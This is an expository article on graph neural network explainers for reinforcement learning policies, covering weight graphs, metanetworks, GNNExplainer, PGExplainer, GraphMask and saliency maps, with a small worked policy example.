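# Graph neural network explainers for the weights and edges of reinforcement learning policies

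## Policies, graphs and importance scores

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It learns a policy, a function that maps its observations to an action or to a probability for each possible action. In most current work the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can find the reason for an action by reading them. Explainers are methods that try to supply a reason, often by giving each part of the network or the situation a number called an importance score. A graph neural network explainer computes these scores on a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and marks the nodes or edges that mattered most.

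Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward of r₂ = 1 adds 0.81 to the return. Training aims to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

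Someone who asks what matters in a policy may mean what affects the probability of an action in one state, or what affects the return over whole episodes. A weight can affect the first without affecting the second. For example, if going left and going right lead to the same reward, a weight that changes the choice between them has no effect on the return.

### A policy with four weights

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on its incoming connections, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

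The example policy is a network of this kind, small enough to check by hand. An agent observes two numbers, x1 and x2, and goes left or right. Input x1 feeds a ReLU unit h1 with weight 2.0, and x2 feeds a ReLU unit h2 with weight 0.5. Both units feed a single output z, h1 with weight 0.5 and h2 with weight 3.0. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this output, called a logit, into the probability of going right. At x = (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 0.5, so z = 0.5 × 2 + 3.0 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the probability is 0.924.

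As a graph, the example policy has five nodes and four edges, which form the chains x1 to h1 to z and x2 to h2 to z. Each edge is labeled with its weight. This is the weight graph, and larger networks can be represented the same way. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) uses it under the name "neural graph" and also labels each node with its unit's bias, a constant that the unit adds to its sum. For the convolutional networks that process images, *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes a variant in which each node is a whole channel and each edge is a whole filter, which is a block of weights.

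### How a graph neural network computes

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input and computes by passing information along the edges. Every node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, and each layer of the GNN revises those lists in three steps. Ao, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *REVEAL-IT*, a method that scores changes in a policy's weights during training, give the steps in a standard form. With s for a node's current list, they are:

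- Message: for each pair of connected nodes i and j, compute mᵢⱼ = MESSAGE(sᵢ, sⱼ, rᵢⱼ), where rᵢⱼ describes the relation between them, such as the weight on the edge.
- Aggregate: combine all the messages that reach node i into one, mᵢ, for instance by adding them. The order of the neighbours must make no difference.
- Update: compute the node's new list as UPDATE(mᵢ, sᵢ), from the combined message and the old list.

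The example policy illustrates message passing. Let a message be the sender's number times the edge weight, let aggregation be a sum and the update a ReLU, and let the inputs keep their values. At x = (1, 1), one round gives 2 at h1 and 0.5 at h2, and a second gives 2.5 at z, which are the same values the policy computes. A GNN explainer learns its message and update functions from data, and its nodes carry longer lists of numbers, but information still travels one edge per layer. After two layers, a node's list can reflect only nodes up to two edges away.

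A GNN uses the same learned functions at every node. According to *Axial Neural Networks for Dimension-Free Foundation Models* (2025), this sharing lets the GNN handle graphs of different sizes and means that renumbering the nodes only renumbers the output. The renumbering property suits weight graphs because hidden units have no natural order. Swapping h1 and h2, along with their weights, doesn't change what the policy computes. A GNN that scores the edges will swap the scores too, whereas an ordinary network that reads the four weights as a list would have to learn from examples that the order is meaningless.

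### The weight graph and the input graph

Some policies also take a graph as their observation, called the input graph. In a team of robots, the nodes may be the robots and the edges the channels over which they communicate. In a tabletop task, the nodes may be blocks and goal positions and the edges the spatial relations between them. Scores on the input graph show which parts of the situation mattered to a decision, such as a particular message or neighbouring block, while scores on the weight graph show which parts of the network mattered. The example policy takes only two numbers as input, so it has a weight graph but no meaningful input graph.

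When the policy is itself a GNN, its input graph is easy to confuse with the graph formed by its weights. The edges of the two graphs do not match up, because the same weights process every edge of the input graph. Cutting one communication channel stops one message between two robots, whereas deleting one weight in the message function alters the messages on every channel. Finding that a channel is important therefore does not show which weights are, so an engineer cannot use that finding to repair or prune the network.

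Published work has scored both kinds of input graph. *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) adapted GNNExplainer to a policy that chooses which block to move, and identified the edges and the feature, such as block height, behind each choice. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) tested how well GNN explainers find the most influential communication channels in multi-agent policies, and claims to be the first empirical evaluation of its kind.

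A count of the wider field makes that claim plausible. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews 238 papers that fall directly within the field. Five represent the policy itself as a graph, and nine more build a graph as a simplified stand-in for an opaque policy, which together make up about 6% of the papers. Even these mostly use other kinds of graph. Two of the five use the structure of a robot's body or of the entities in its task, which comes close to an input graph. Two write the policy as a state machine, and one writes it as sets of logical clauses. In most of the nine stand-ins, a node is a group of similar states and an edge is an action with the transition that follows, so the graph maps the agent's behaviour and omits the weights.

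The count probably misses some relevant work. Saulières includes papers only up to 2024, does not cite REVEAL-IT, and sorts methods by the form of their explanation, so an explainer that scores edges could be listed under another heading. Still, saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels of an image, account for 32 papers alone. Only 55 of the 238 papers compare their explanations with those of another method for reinforcement learning.

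A separate literature does the reverse, using reinforcement learning to explain neural networks. In *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that builds an explanation of a GNN's prediction edge by edge. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent that prunes the computation graph of the language model GPT-2 small down to a circuit, the sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

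### Why "importance" needs a definition

One way to rank the importance of the four weights in the example policy is by size, which puts h2–z (3.0) first, then x1–h1 (2.0), then the two weights of 0.5. Another is to delete each edge in turn, by setting its weight to zero, and run the policy again.

| Edge deleted | Its weight | Probability of "right" at x = (1, 1) | Probability of "right" at x = (1, −1) |
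|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.924 | 0.731 |
| x1–h1 | 2.0 | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| h1–z | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| x2–h2 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| h2–z | 3.0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

At x = (1, 1), deleting x2–h2 changes the output more than deleting x1–h1, although the weight on x1–h1 is four times as large. This is because a weight's effect on the output also depends on the other weight in its chain. The chain through h1 multiplies its input by 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the chain through h2 by 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5.

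An edge's size also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Raising x1–h1 from 2.0 to 20 and cutting h1–z from 0.5 to 0.05 leaves the policy's probability unchanged for every possible input. The deletion score of x1–h1 also stays the same, even though its size has increased tenfold.

The effect of deleting an edge depends on the state. At x = (1, −1), the sum into h2 is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero. Deleting x2–h2 then changes nothing, and the decision depends on x1–h1 alone. The importance of x2–h2 over a run of the policy therefore depends on how often the agent meets states in which x2 is positive. In reinforcement learning, unlike image classification, the agent's actions help determine which states come next, so a deletion can change the states over which importance was meant to be averaged.

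Importance scores depend just as much on which output is measured. If the agent always takes the more probable action, it goes right whichever single edge is missing, because every probability in the (1, 1) column is above 0.5. Measured by the action taken, no edge has any importance there. Deleting both chains together lowers the probability to 0.5, a fall of 0.424, while the two separate falls (0.107 and 0.193) add up to only 0.300. On the logit, the separate falls of 1.0 and 1.5 do add up to the joint fall of 2.5. An importance score therefore means little unless we know which states it covers, which output it concerns and what kind of change to the network it measures.

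### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is the degree to which importance scores match what the policy depends on. The idea comes from research on explaining models in general. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language processing, calls an interpretation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. It argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and it suggests that the degree may differ between regions of the input space. In the example policy, a ranking that puts x2–h2 above x1–h1 is right at (1, 1) and wrong at (1, −1).

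Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. In the block-moving study, the important edges always touched the block that the policy had selected. A person would expect this, so the explanation is plausible, but a policy could also be relying on something no person would think of. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need an explanation.

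Ao and colleagues report that using their explanations to choose training tasks leads to faster learning and better final performance. This gain is worth having whatever its cause, but it proves little about whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The same could happen in training. A score that rises whenever a task has improved the return would help to pick good tasks even if it were assigned to the wrong edges.

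*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may give different results across tasks and models. Fidelity measures, which turn removals like those in the table into a number, are such proxies. Researchers who study a policy's weights do have the advantage of being able to inspect and change every weight.

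A proxy that sounds reasonable can still give the wrong result on weights. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many existing tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and they leave open whether this assumption is sound. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it explains two identically behaving models differently. Scoring weights by size rightly fails this test on the rescaled policy above. But the test can also reject correct scores. If h2 is split into two identical units, each fed by x2 with weight 0.5 and each feeding z with weight 1.5, the policy behaves as before in every state. Deleting the edge into one of these units lowers the probability at (1, 1) only to 0.852, whereas deleting x2–h2 in the original lowered it to 0.731. The smaller drop is the correct score, because each unit matters less while the other is still there, but a test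 that requires equal scores for equal behaviour would count it as an error.

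## How a graph explainer learns its scores

Before an explainer can score a policy network, someone has to encode the network as a graph. The explainer can score only the nodes and edges in that graph, so the encoding determines which parts of the policy can count as important. An optimizer then produces the scores by searching for a small part of the graph that gives nearly the same output as the whole graph.

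### Writing a network as a graph

The example policy has no biases and uses each weight in one place, so its graph is easy to draw. Larger networks require more decisions about how to draw the graph. Most of the thinking on these decisions comes from work on graph metanetworks, which are GNNs that take another network's weights as input.

Biases can be represented as node features or as edges, and an explainer that scores only edges will miss them if they are node features. In the neural graphs of the first section, each bias is a node feature of its unit. In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) instead give each layer an extra bias node and draw each bias as an edge from that node to its unit, so an edge-only explainer scores the biases along with the weights. They chose this design so that the biases of a layer can influence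 one another within a single GNN layer.

Another choice is whether a weight that the network uses many times gets one edge or one edge per use. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over an image, so a graph with one edge per use grows quickly. In an example from Lim and colleagues, a 2 × 2 filter that moves over a 4 × 4 image in steps of two takes 16 edges for four weights. They prefer a graph with one edge per weight, which they call a parameter graph. An explainer on the larger graph could score the same weight differently at each position in the image, which would help show which parts of the image the policy used. Pruning needs one score per weight, so it needs the parameter graph.

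Nodes also need labels for their position. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) gives the same label to units that can trade places without changing the function, and gives every other node its own label. In the example policy, h1 and h2 would share a label, while x1, x2 and z would each have their own. Without such labels, a GNN could treat x1 and x2 as interchangeable, although they are different measurements.

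### Reordering and rescaling

Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, does not change its output. A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is the ReLU. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ reorders the hidden units, where P is a permutation matrix, which only shuffles rows. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x), and Pᵀ then undoes P. In the example policy, W₁ has the rows (2.0, 0) and (0, 0.5), and W₂ is (0.5, 3.0). After the swap, W₁ has the rows (0, 0.5) and (2.0, 0), and W₂ is (3.0, 0.5). At x = (1, 1), the hidden units are 0.5 and 2, and z is 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, as before. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, all of which give the same function.

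Lim and colleagues prove the general result that any renumbering of the nodes that preserves connections, node types and shared weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A GNN uses the same functions at every node, so renumbering the nodes reorders its outputs in the same way.

This property limits what the scores can explain. When h2 is split into two identical units, swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so a GNN that scores the edges must give the same scores to the corresponding edges of both units. The scores can't show that either unit alone would be enough.

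ReLU networks have a second symmetry, which the first section used to rescale x1–h1 and h1–z. Because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for any positive a, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a leaves the network's output unchanged. Rescaling the other chain this way changes the ranking of weights by size. Multiplying x2–h2 by 10 raises it to 5.0, and dividing h2–z by 10 lowers it to 0.3. This moves x2–h2 from joint smallest to largest and h2–z from largest to smallest. A GNN that handles only reordering treats 5.0 and 0.3 as new edge features, so its scores may change.

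ScaleGMN, introduced by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues in 2024, is a graph metanetwork that handles both symmetries by tracking how each quantity scales. After the change above, the list of numbers at h2 is ten times larger and the feature on h2–z is ten times smaller. ScaleGMN computes the message from h2 to z using their product, so the message stays the same. Where it needs a quantity that doesn't depend on scale, it divides a list of numbers by its norm. An importance score shouldn't depend on scale either, and the deletion scores in the first section don't.

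Accounting for the symmetries greatly improved accuracy in tests by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues. They trained metanetworks to identify handwritten digits from the weights of small networks that each store one image. An ordinary network given the weights as a flat list was right 17.6% of the time, against about 10% for guessing. A graph metanetwork that handles only reordering reached 91.4%, and ScaleGMN reached 96.6%. On images of clothing, the three networks scored 19.9%, 68.0% and 80.5%, respectively.

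However, these image-storing networks use sine functions, and the scaling symmetry of a sine unit is only a change of sign. Predicting the accuracy of small image classifiers from their weights is a closer test for ReLU. ScaleGMN's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.928 with the true accuracies, compared with 0.901 for the metanetwork that handles only reordering, whose result varied by 0.060 between runs. A simple predictor that used summary statistics of the weights reached 0.914. There is strong evidence for handling reordering but only weak evidence that ReLU rescaling needs special treatment, at least for this task.

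In *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, Kuipers, Byrman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of ScaleGMN's scaling step by removing only that step. Their metanetworks take a trained network and produce new weights for it in one pass. When the goal was to shrink the weights while keeping accuracy, the full version cut the total size of the weights in fully connected networks by 85.2%, compared with 77.4% without the scaling step, and kept more of the accuracy. In convolutional networks the gap was smaller (87.6% compared with 85.3%), and when accuracy was the only goal, the version without the scaling step did slightly better. They prove that a convolutional layer has less freedom to rescale than a fully connected one, which would explain the pattern. These figures are for tanh units, which again allow only sign changes.

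### Metanetworks that prune

*Meta Pruning via Graph Metanetworks* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) trains a GNN to change a network's weights so that the network becomes easier to prune. The GNN computes a correction for every weight, multiplies it by a small factor such as 0.01 and adds it to the original. Its training loss has one term for the accuracy of the new network and one for sparsity. The importance score used to rank weights for pruning is a fixed formula, the size of all the weights that must be removed along with a channel. The GNN therefore doesn't learn to score importance, as an explainer would, but in effect adjusts the network until this crude score works well on it.

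That is a sensible way to prune, but it is flawed as an explanation because the scores describe the rewritten network and may not show what the original depended on. Liu and colleagues also report the same results whether they trained the GNN on one, two or eight networks, a finding that could still be useful for policies. They attribute this to the GNN working on local neighbourhoods, so a single network already supplies many examples.

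Kuipers and colleagues also call their shrunken networks sparse, meaning that the sum of absolute weights is lower. In a ReLU network, that sum can fall without changing the function the network computes, so smaller weights are not necessarily less important. For example, setting both x2–h2 and h2–z to about 1.22 keeps their product at 1.5 but lowers their sum from 3.5 to 2.45.

Metanetworks have had trouble with large networks because the computation they need grows with the number of weights. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) state that all but one earlier metanetwork had been applied only to networks with at most tens of thousands of parameters. The exception handled a language model of about 111 million parameters, but it had to sample 5% of the edges and still took more than ten seconds per prediction. The 2026 design merges the nodes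 of a layer, attention head or block into one and does most of its computing on the smaller graph, which let the researchers process image models of up to 86 million parameters. Many control policies are small enough not to need this, since two hidden layers of 64 units are connected by just 4,096 weights.

The larger gap is that these groups trained their metanetworks on image classifiers, image-storing networks and a few language models, not on policies. The metanetworks also learned from known answers, such as a classifier's measured accuracy. Nobody knows the true importance of every edge in a policy, so an explainer needs a different training signal.

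### GNNExplainer: one mask per prediction

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) learns its scores from the model it explains. It starts with a trained GNN and one of that GNN's predictions, and looks for a small subgraph of the input that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Here, the predictor means the model whose output the subgraph must preserve. When the graph is a weight graph, the predictor may be the policy itself, with some weights scaled down or removed. It may also be a separate GNN that takes the weight graph as input and predicts something about the policy, such as how much a weight update raises its return, as in REVEAL-IT. In that case, the scores show what the separate GNN depends on.

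The starting point is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. Let Y be the predicted label, here left or right, and let G_S be the subgraph that the explainer keeps. Ying and colleagues set out to

maximize MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p it equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The method also selects node features, which the derivation below leaves out. It gets from this formula to something a computer can minimize as follows:

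1. Drop H(Y). The predictor is fixed, so this term is the same for every subgraph, and maximizing the difference means minimizing H(Y | G = G_S), the uncertainty left when the predictor receives only the subgraph.
2. Replace the choice of a subgraph with a probability for each edge. Four edges have only 16 subgraphs, but 300 edges have more than 10⁹⁰. Treat the edges as independent, so that the probability of a subgraph is a product over edges.
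3. Run the predictor once on the average graph, in which each edge is scaled by its probability. This stands in for an average of the entropy over all the random subgraphs.
4. Give each edge a free parameter, collect these in a table M, and pass them through the logistic function σ to get values between 0 and 1. The result, σ(M), is the edge mask.
5. Replace the entropy with the ordinary loss for the label ŷ that the predictor chose on the full graph, −log P(Y = ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M)). Here A holds the edges of the original graph and ⊙ multiplies each one by its mask value.
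6. Add penalties. With m for the mask value of an edge, the objective becomes: minimize −log P(Y = ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M)) + λ₁ Σ m + λ₂ Σ H(m).

The λ₁ term keeps the explanation small. The λ₂ term pushes each mask value toward 0 or 1, because it is zero at those values and highest at 0.5. Gradient descent adjusts M for 100 to 300 rounds. The explainer then drops the edges whose values fall below a threshold, and the remaining edges form the explanation subgraph.

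Several of these steps do not strictly follow the formula they start from. True mutual information averages over the possible values of both quantities and cannot be negative. Here the subgraph is fixed, so the result can be negative. In the example policy at (1, 1), the full network's output has an entropy of 0.269 nats. Keeping only the chain through h2 raises the entropy to 0.475 nats, so the formula gives −0.206.

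The third step is supposed to rest on Jensen's inequality, which compares a function's average value with its value at the average input. Ying and colleagues assume that the loss is convex (curves upward) and describe the new objective as an upper bound on the old one, but for a convex function it is a lower bound. For example, if masks on x1–h1 and x2–h2 keep each edge with probability 0.5, the average prediction loss over the four possible networks is 0.322, while the loss of the average network is 0.252. A low loss on the average graph therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on the subgraphs it stands for. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumption doesn't hold for neural networks, and they defend the objective on the grounds that, with penalties added, minimizing it often leads to good explanations in their experiments.

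Treating edges as independent also prevents the explainer from representing rules such as "keep both of these or neither", which describes the two edges of a chain, or "keep either of these", which describes the twin units.

The fifth step changes which edges count as important. Minimizing entropy alone could favor a mask that makes the policy go left with high confidence. The new loss prevents that by fixing the action, but it rewards any rise in that action's probability, so an edge that lowers the probability looks unimportant. Suppose h1–z had the weight −0.5. At (1, 1), z would be 0.5 and the probability of going right 0.622. Deleting x1–h1 would raise the probability to 0.818 and lower the loss from 0.474 to 0.201. GNNExplainer would therefore drop this edge even with no size penalty, although deleting it changes the probability by almost 0.2.

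### The penalty decides how much is important

A loss that compares the whole output before and after masking avoids the last problem. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of p log(p/q) over the actions, where p is the full policy's probability for an action and q is the masked policy's. It is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more, whether masking raises or lowers an action's probability.

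For the example policy at (1, 1), let the masks on x1–h1 and x2–h2 each be 0 or 1, with the other two edges unchanged. The objective is the divergence plus a penalty L for each edge whose mask is 1.

| Edges kept | Probability of "right" | KL divergence (nats) | Objective at L = 0.1 | Objective at L = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.924 | 0 | 0.200 | **0.040** |
| x2–h2 only | 0.818 | 0.047 | **0.147** | 0.067 |
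| x1–h1 only | 0.731 | 0.121 | 0.221 | 0.141 |
| neither | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The best mask keeps both x1–h1 and x2–h2 at L = 0.02, only x2–h2 at L = 0.1, and neither above L = 0.378. It drops x1–h1 once L passes 0.047, the penalty for losing that edge. The policy is the same throughout, and the person who sets L determines how many edges are kept. A mask that keeps only x2–h2 therefore shows that this edge matters more than x1–h1, not that x1–h1 doesn't matter.

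Soft masks have the same problem. If the masks can take any value between 0 and 1 and the penalty is L times their sum, x1–h1 scores 0.74 at L = 0.02 and 0.04 at L = 0.1, while x2–h2 gets the full score of 1 at both settings. Deleting x1–h1 lowers the probability of going right by 0.107, but a reader who sees only the 0.04 would think the edge nearly irrelevant.

The effect of the penalty depends on the loss. When GNNExplainer's loss replaces the divergence, the objective at L = 0.1 is 0.279 for both edges and 0.301 for x2–h2 alone, so the best mask now keeps both. Scores from explainers with different losses are therefore hard to compare even when the penalties are equal.

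Published tests often use the known correct answer to help set the size of the explanation. Ying and colleagues planted small patterns, such as five-node "houses", in artificial graphs and checked whether the explainer found the edges of the pattern that determined a node's label. They set the explanation's size to that of the planted pattern. On this kind of data, GNNExplainer beat a gradient method and an attention method by 17.1% on average. No one knows the right size for a policy in advance, so reporting scores for several values of L would be more honest than reporting one.

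### PGExplainer: one explainer for many predictions

GNNExplainer runs a new optimization for each prediction and reuses nothing from earlier ones, so explaining an agent that acts for a thousand steps would take a thousand separate optimizations. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, an amortized explainer. It trains a small network once over many cases, and this network then scores each new case in a single pass.

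The small network reads the node embeddings, the lists of numbers that the predictor has computed for each node by its last message-passing layer. To score the edge between nodes i and j when the prediction concerns a whole graph, it takes the two embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ and computes a logit:

ωᵢⱼ = MLP([zᵢ; zⱼ]),

where MLP is an ordinary fully connected network, here with one hidden layer of 64 units. If the prediction concerns a single node v, the input also includes z_v, because an edge may matter for one node and not for another. The probability of keeping the edge is θ = 1/(1 + e^(−ω)).

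To train this network, the method has to draw subgraphs with these probabilities and see how the predictor's output changes. A draw that is simply 0 or 1 blocks the gradient, since a tiny change in ω usually leaves the draw as it was. PGExplainer uses a relaxed draw, the binary concrete distribution:

ê = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/τ), with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

All the randomness is in ε, so the mask value ê varies smoothly with ω and gradients can pass through. Lowering the temperature τ pushes the mask values closer to 0 or 1. For example, with ω = 2, which means a keeping probability of 0.88, and a draw of ε = 0.3, the mask value is 0.56 at τ = 5, 0.64 at τ = 2, and practically 1 at τ = 0.1. Luo and colleagues lower τ from 5 to 2 during training because they found that fairly high temperatures work well. Their training graphs therefore consist mostly of partly kept edges,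 whereas in the theory each edge is either kept or removed.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between the predictor's output on the full graph and its output on the sampled graph, summed over all training cases and several samples for each. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus a constant, so it would rank the example policy's four masks as the table does. Because PGExplainer averages the loss over samples, it needs no counterpart to GNNExplainer's third step, but it still treats the edges as independent. PGExplainer also has size and entropy penalties. Luo and colleagues describe the size penalty as the sum of the absolute logits, but penalizing the logits would pull every probability toward one half. To make explanations smaller, the penalty has to apply to the mask values.

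PGExplainer's clearest gain is speed. Luo and colleagues report that it explains a new case up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, excluding the time to train PGExplainer. They justify leaving out training time by showing that a few training cases are enough. As they increased the number of training cases from one to 30, accuracy on new cases rose and varied less between runs.

PGExplainer also ranked the right edges higher than the best rival did, by up to 13.0% for predictions about nodes and 24.7% for predictions about whole graphs. The tests used planted patterns like those above and molecules with known harmful groups. PGExplainer's developers attribute the improvement to training on many cases, which forces the network to find what they share, while a mask fitted to one case can pick up details peculiar to it. This is plausible, but these tests are unusually favorable to such a network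 because every case of a class contains the same pattern.

However, a shared network can't tailor its explanation to a case that works differently from the rest. This limitation becomes serious on a weight graph, because the weights are the same in every state. If the node embeddings depend only on the weights, the explainer has to produce the same mask for every state.

In the example policy with L = 0.1, the best mask keeps only x2–h2 at (1, 1) but only x1–h1 at (1, −1), where the chain through h2 is inactive. If both states are equally common, the best shared mask keeps only x1–h1, with an average objective of 0.160, compared with 0.179 for x2–h2 alone. Using that mask to explain the choice at (1, 1) would pick out the wrong edge. Adding each unit's current activation to its node features would let the scores vary with the state.

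According to *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, a guide for the GNN software library PyG, the library's version of PGExplainer also returns only an edge mask and raises an error if the user asks for a node mask. GNNExplainer in the same library can return both. In a weight graph, PGExplainer therefore gives no direct score to a hidden unit, or to a bias stored as a node feature. A user could add up the scores of a unit's edges, but the independence assumption makes such a sum hard to interpret.

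### Hard masks and unfamiliar graphs

If a mask keeps an edge only partly, for example by scaling its message to a tenth of its size, the message still carries all its information, and a later layer that normalizes its inputs can undo the scaling. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2021) introduced GraphMask, which uses gates that can close completely. GraphMask draws a relaxed value for each gate much as PGExplainer does, stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Gates then have a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or 1, while gradients still pass through the values in between. Each edge has a separate gate in every layer of the GNN, and a closed gate replaces the message with a learned constant vector.

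GraphMask also has a different goal, which is to find the fewest edges that keep the divergence from the original output below a tolerance β. On the example policy, a tolerance of 0.05 nats keeps only x2–h2, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires both edges. The cutoff is still a human choice, but it is easier to defend because β is the amount of change in the output one is willing to accept. Minimizing the number of edges can also produce ties. At β = 0.13, either edge alone meets the tolerance, so the objective doesn't favor the one that matters more.

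Schlichtkrull and colleagues amortise for a reason other than speed. An optimizer that fits a mask to a single prediction can find a small subgraph that happens to produce that prediction, whether or not the model works that way. A shared network must instead use the model's internal state to predict which messages can be dropped, following a rule that holds across many cases. This constraint limits how well PGExplainer can tailor its masks to individual predictions, but it also makes such spurious explanations harder to produce.

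The predictor was trained on whole graphs, so a graph with most of its edges missing may be unlike any in its training data. Closing gates completely makes this problem worse. If the output then changes, the cause may be the missing information or just the unusual input. MixupExplainer (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) tries to keep the input similar to the training graphs by joining the explanation subgraph of one graph to the unimportant remainder of another, randomly chosen graph. It then gives the combined graph to the predictor. If the subgraph contains what the prediction needs, the output should stay the same. The method adds this step to the training of GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, which still produces the mask.

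MixupExplainer's remedy carries over fairly naturally to input graphs, since the same few robots or blocks can be put into different surroundings. Weight graphs are harder. When the policy itself is the predictor, a masked network still computes a definite output, however odd that network may be. When the predictor is a separate GNN trained on complete policies, the masked weight graph is the kind of unfamiliar input that MixupExplainer is meant to avoid, but its remedy is difficult to apply. There is no reason to expect unit 12 in one policy to do the same job as unit 12 in another. Joining the important weights of one policy to the remainder of the other would therefore probably produce a network that behaves like neither, and the GNN would again receive a graph unlike those it was trained on.

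## Saliency, gradient and information-theoretic scores

Methods older than learned masks score the parts of a policy using derivatives, small changes to the input or statistics of the units' activity, and they often need less compute. Saliency maps score inputs, gradient methods can score single weights, and mutual information scores units. Susceptibilities, which were first applied to reinforcement learning in 2026, score whole layers. All of these methods start from a policy that is at least partly trained. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) defend this approach in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that models built to be interpretable from the start cope less well with complex tasks.

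### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

The simplest saliency map is the derivative of the output with respect to each input. At x = (1, 1) in the example policy, a tiny increase in x1 raises z by the same amount, and a tiny increase in x2 raises z by 1.5 times that increase, so the scores are 1.0 and 1.5. At (1, −1) they are 1.0 and 0, because h2 is inactive. A single backward pass computes the scores for all inputs.

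Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to read for agents that play Atari video games. They point out that changing an image along its gradient tends to produce an image that would never occur in the game. Their alternative blurs a small patch of the frame and measures how far the policy's logits move:

S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with one blurred patch, and u lists the logits, one per action. Doing this at every fifth pixel in both directions of an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 runs of the network and produces a heat map. A second map uses the agent's estimate of future reward in place of the logits.

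In Pong, the saliency map showed that the agent responded mostly to its own paddle, and hardly to the ball, while lining up its winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that exploits Pong's predictable built-in opponent. In another experiment, they added pixels to each frame that encoded an expert agent's preferred move. The maps helped non-experts spot agents that relied on these pixels.

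The scores depend on what replaces the missing information. Suppose the "blur" for the example policy replaces one input with the average of both. At (1, 1) the average is 1, so nothing changes and both inputs score 0. Replacing an input with zero instead gives scores of ½ × 1.0² = 0.5 for x1 and ½ × 1.5² = 1.125 for x2. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the replacement and the size of the changed patches among the choices that affect perturbation tests.

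### From a map to a claim about behaviour

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object to how researchers use saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that cited saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a further experiment to check it.

They then ran such experiments, using versions of Atari games whose state they could change directly. In Breakout, players knock bricks out of a wall with a ball, and a popular claim is that trained agents aim at tunnels through the wall. The tunnel was salient in their agent's maps. However, saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the bricks to one side and strengthened when they shifted them to the other, so the agent's response depended on where the tunnel was.

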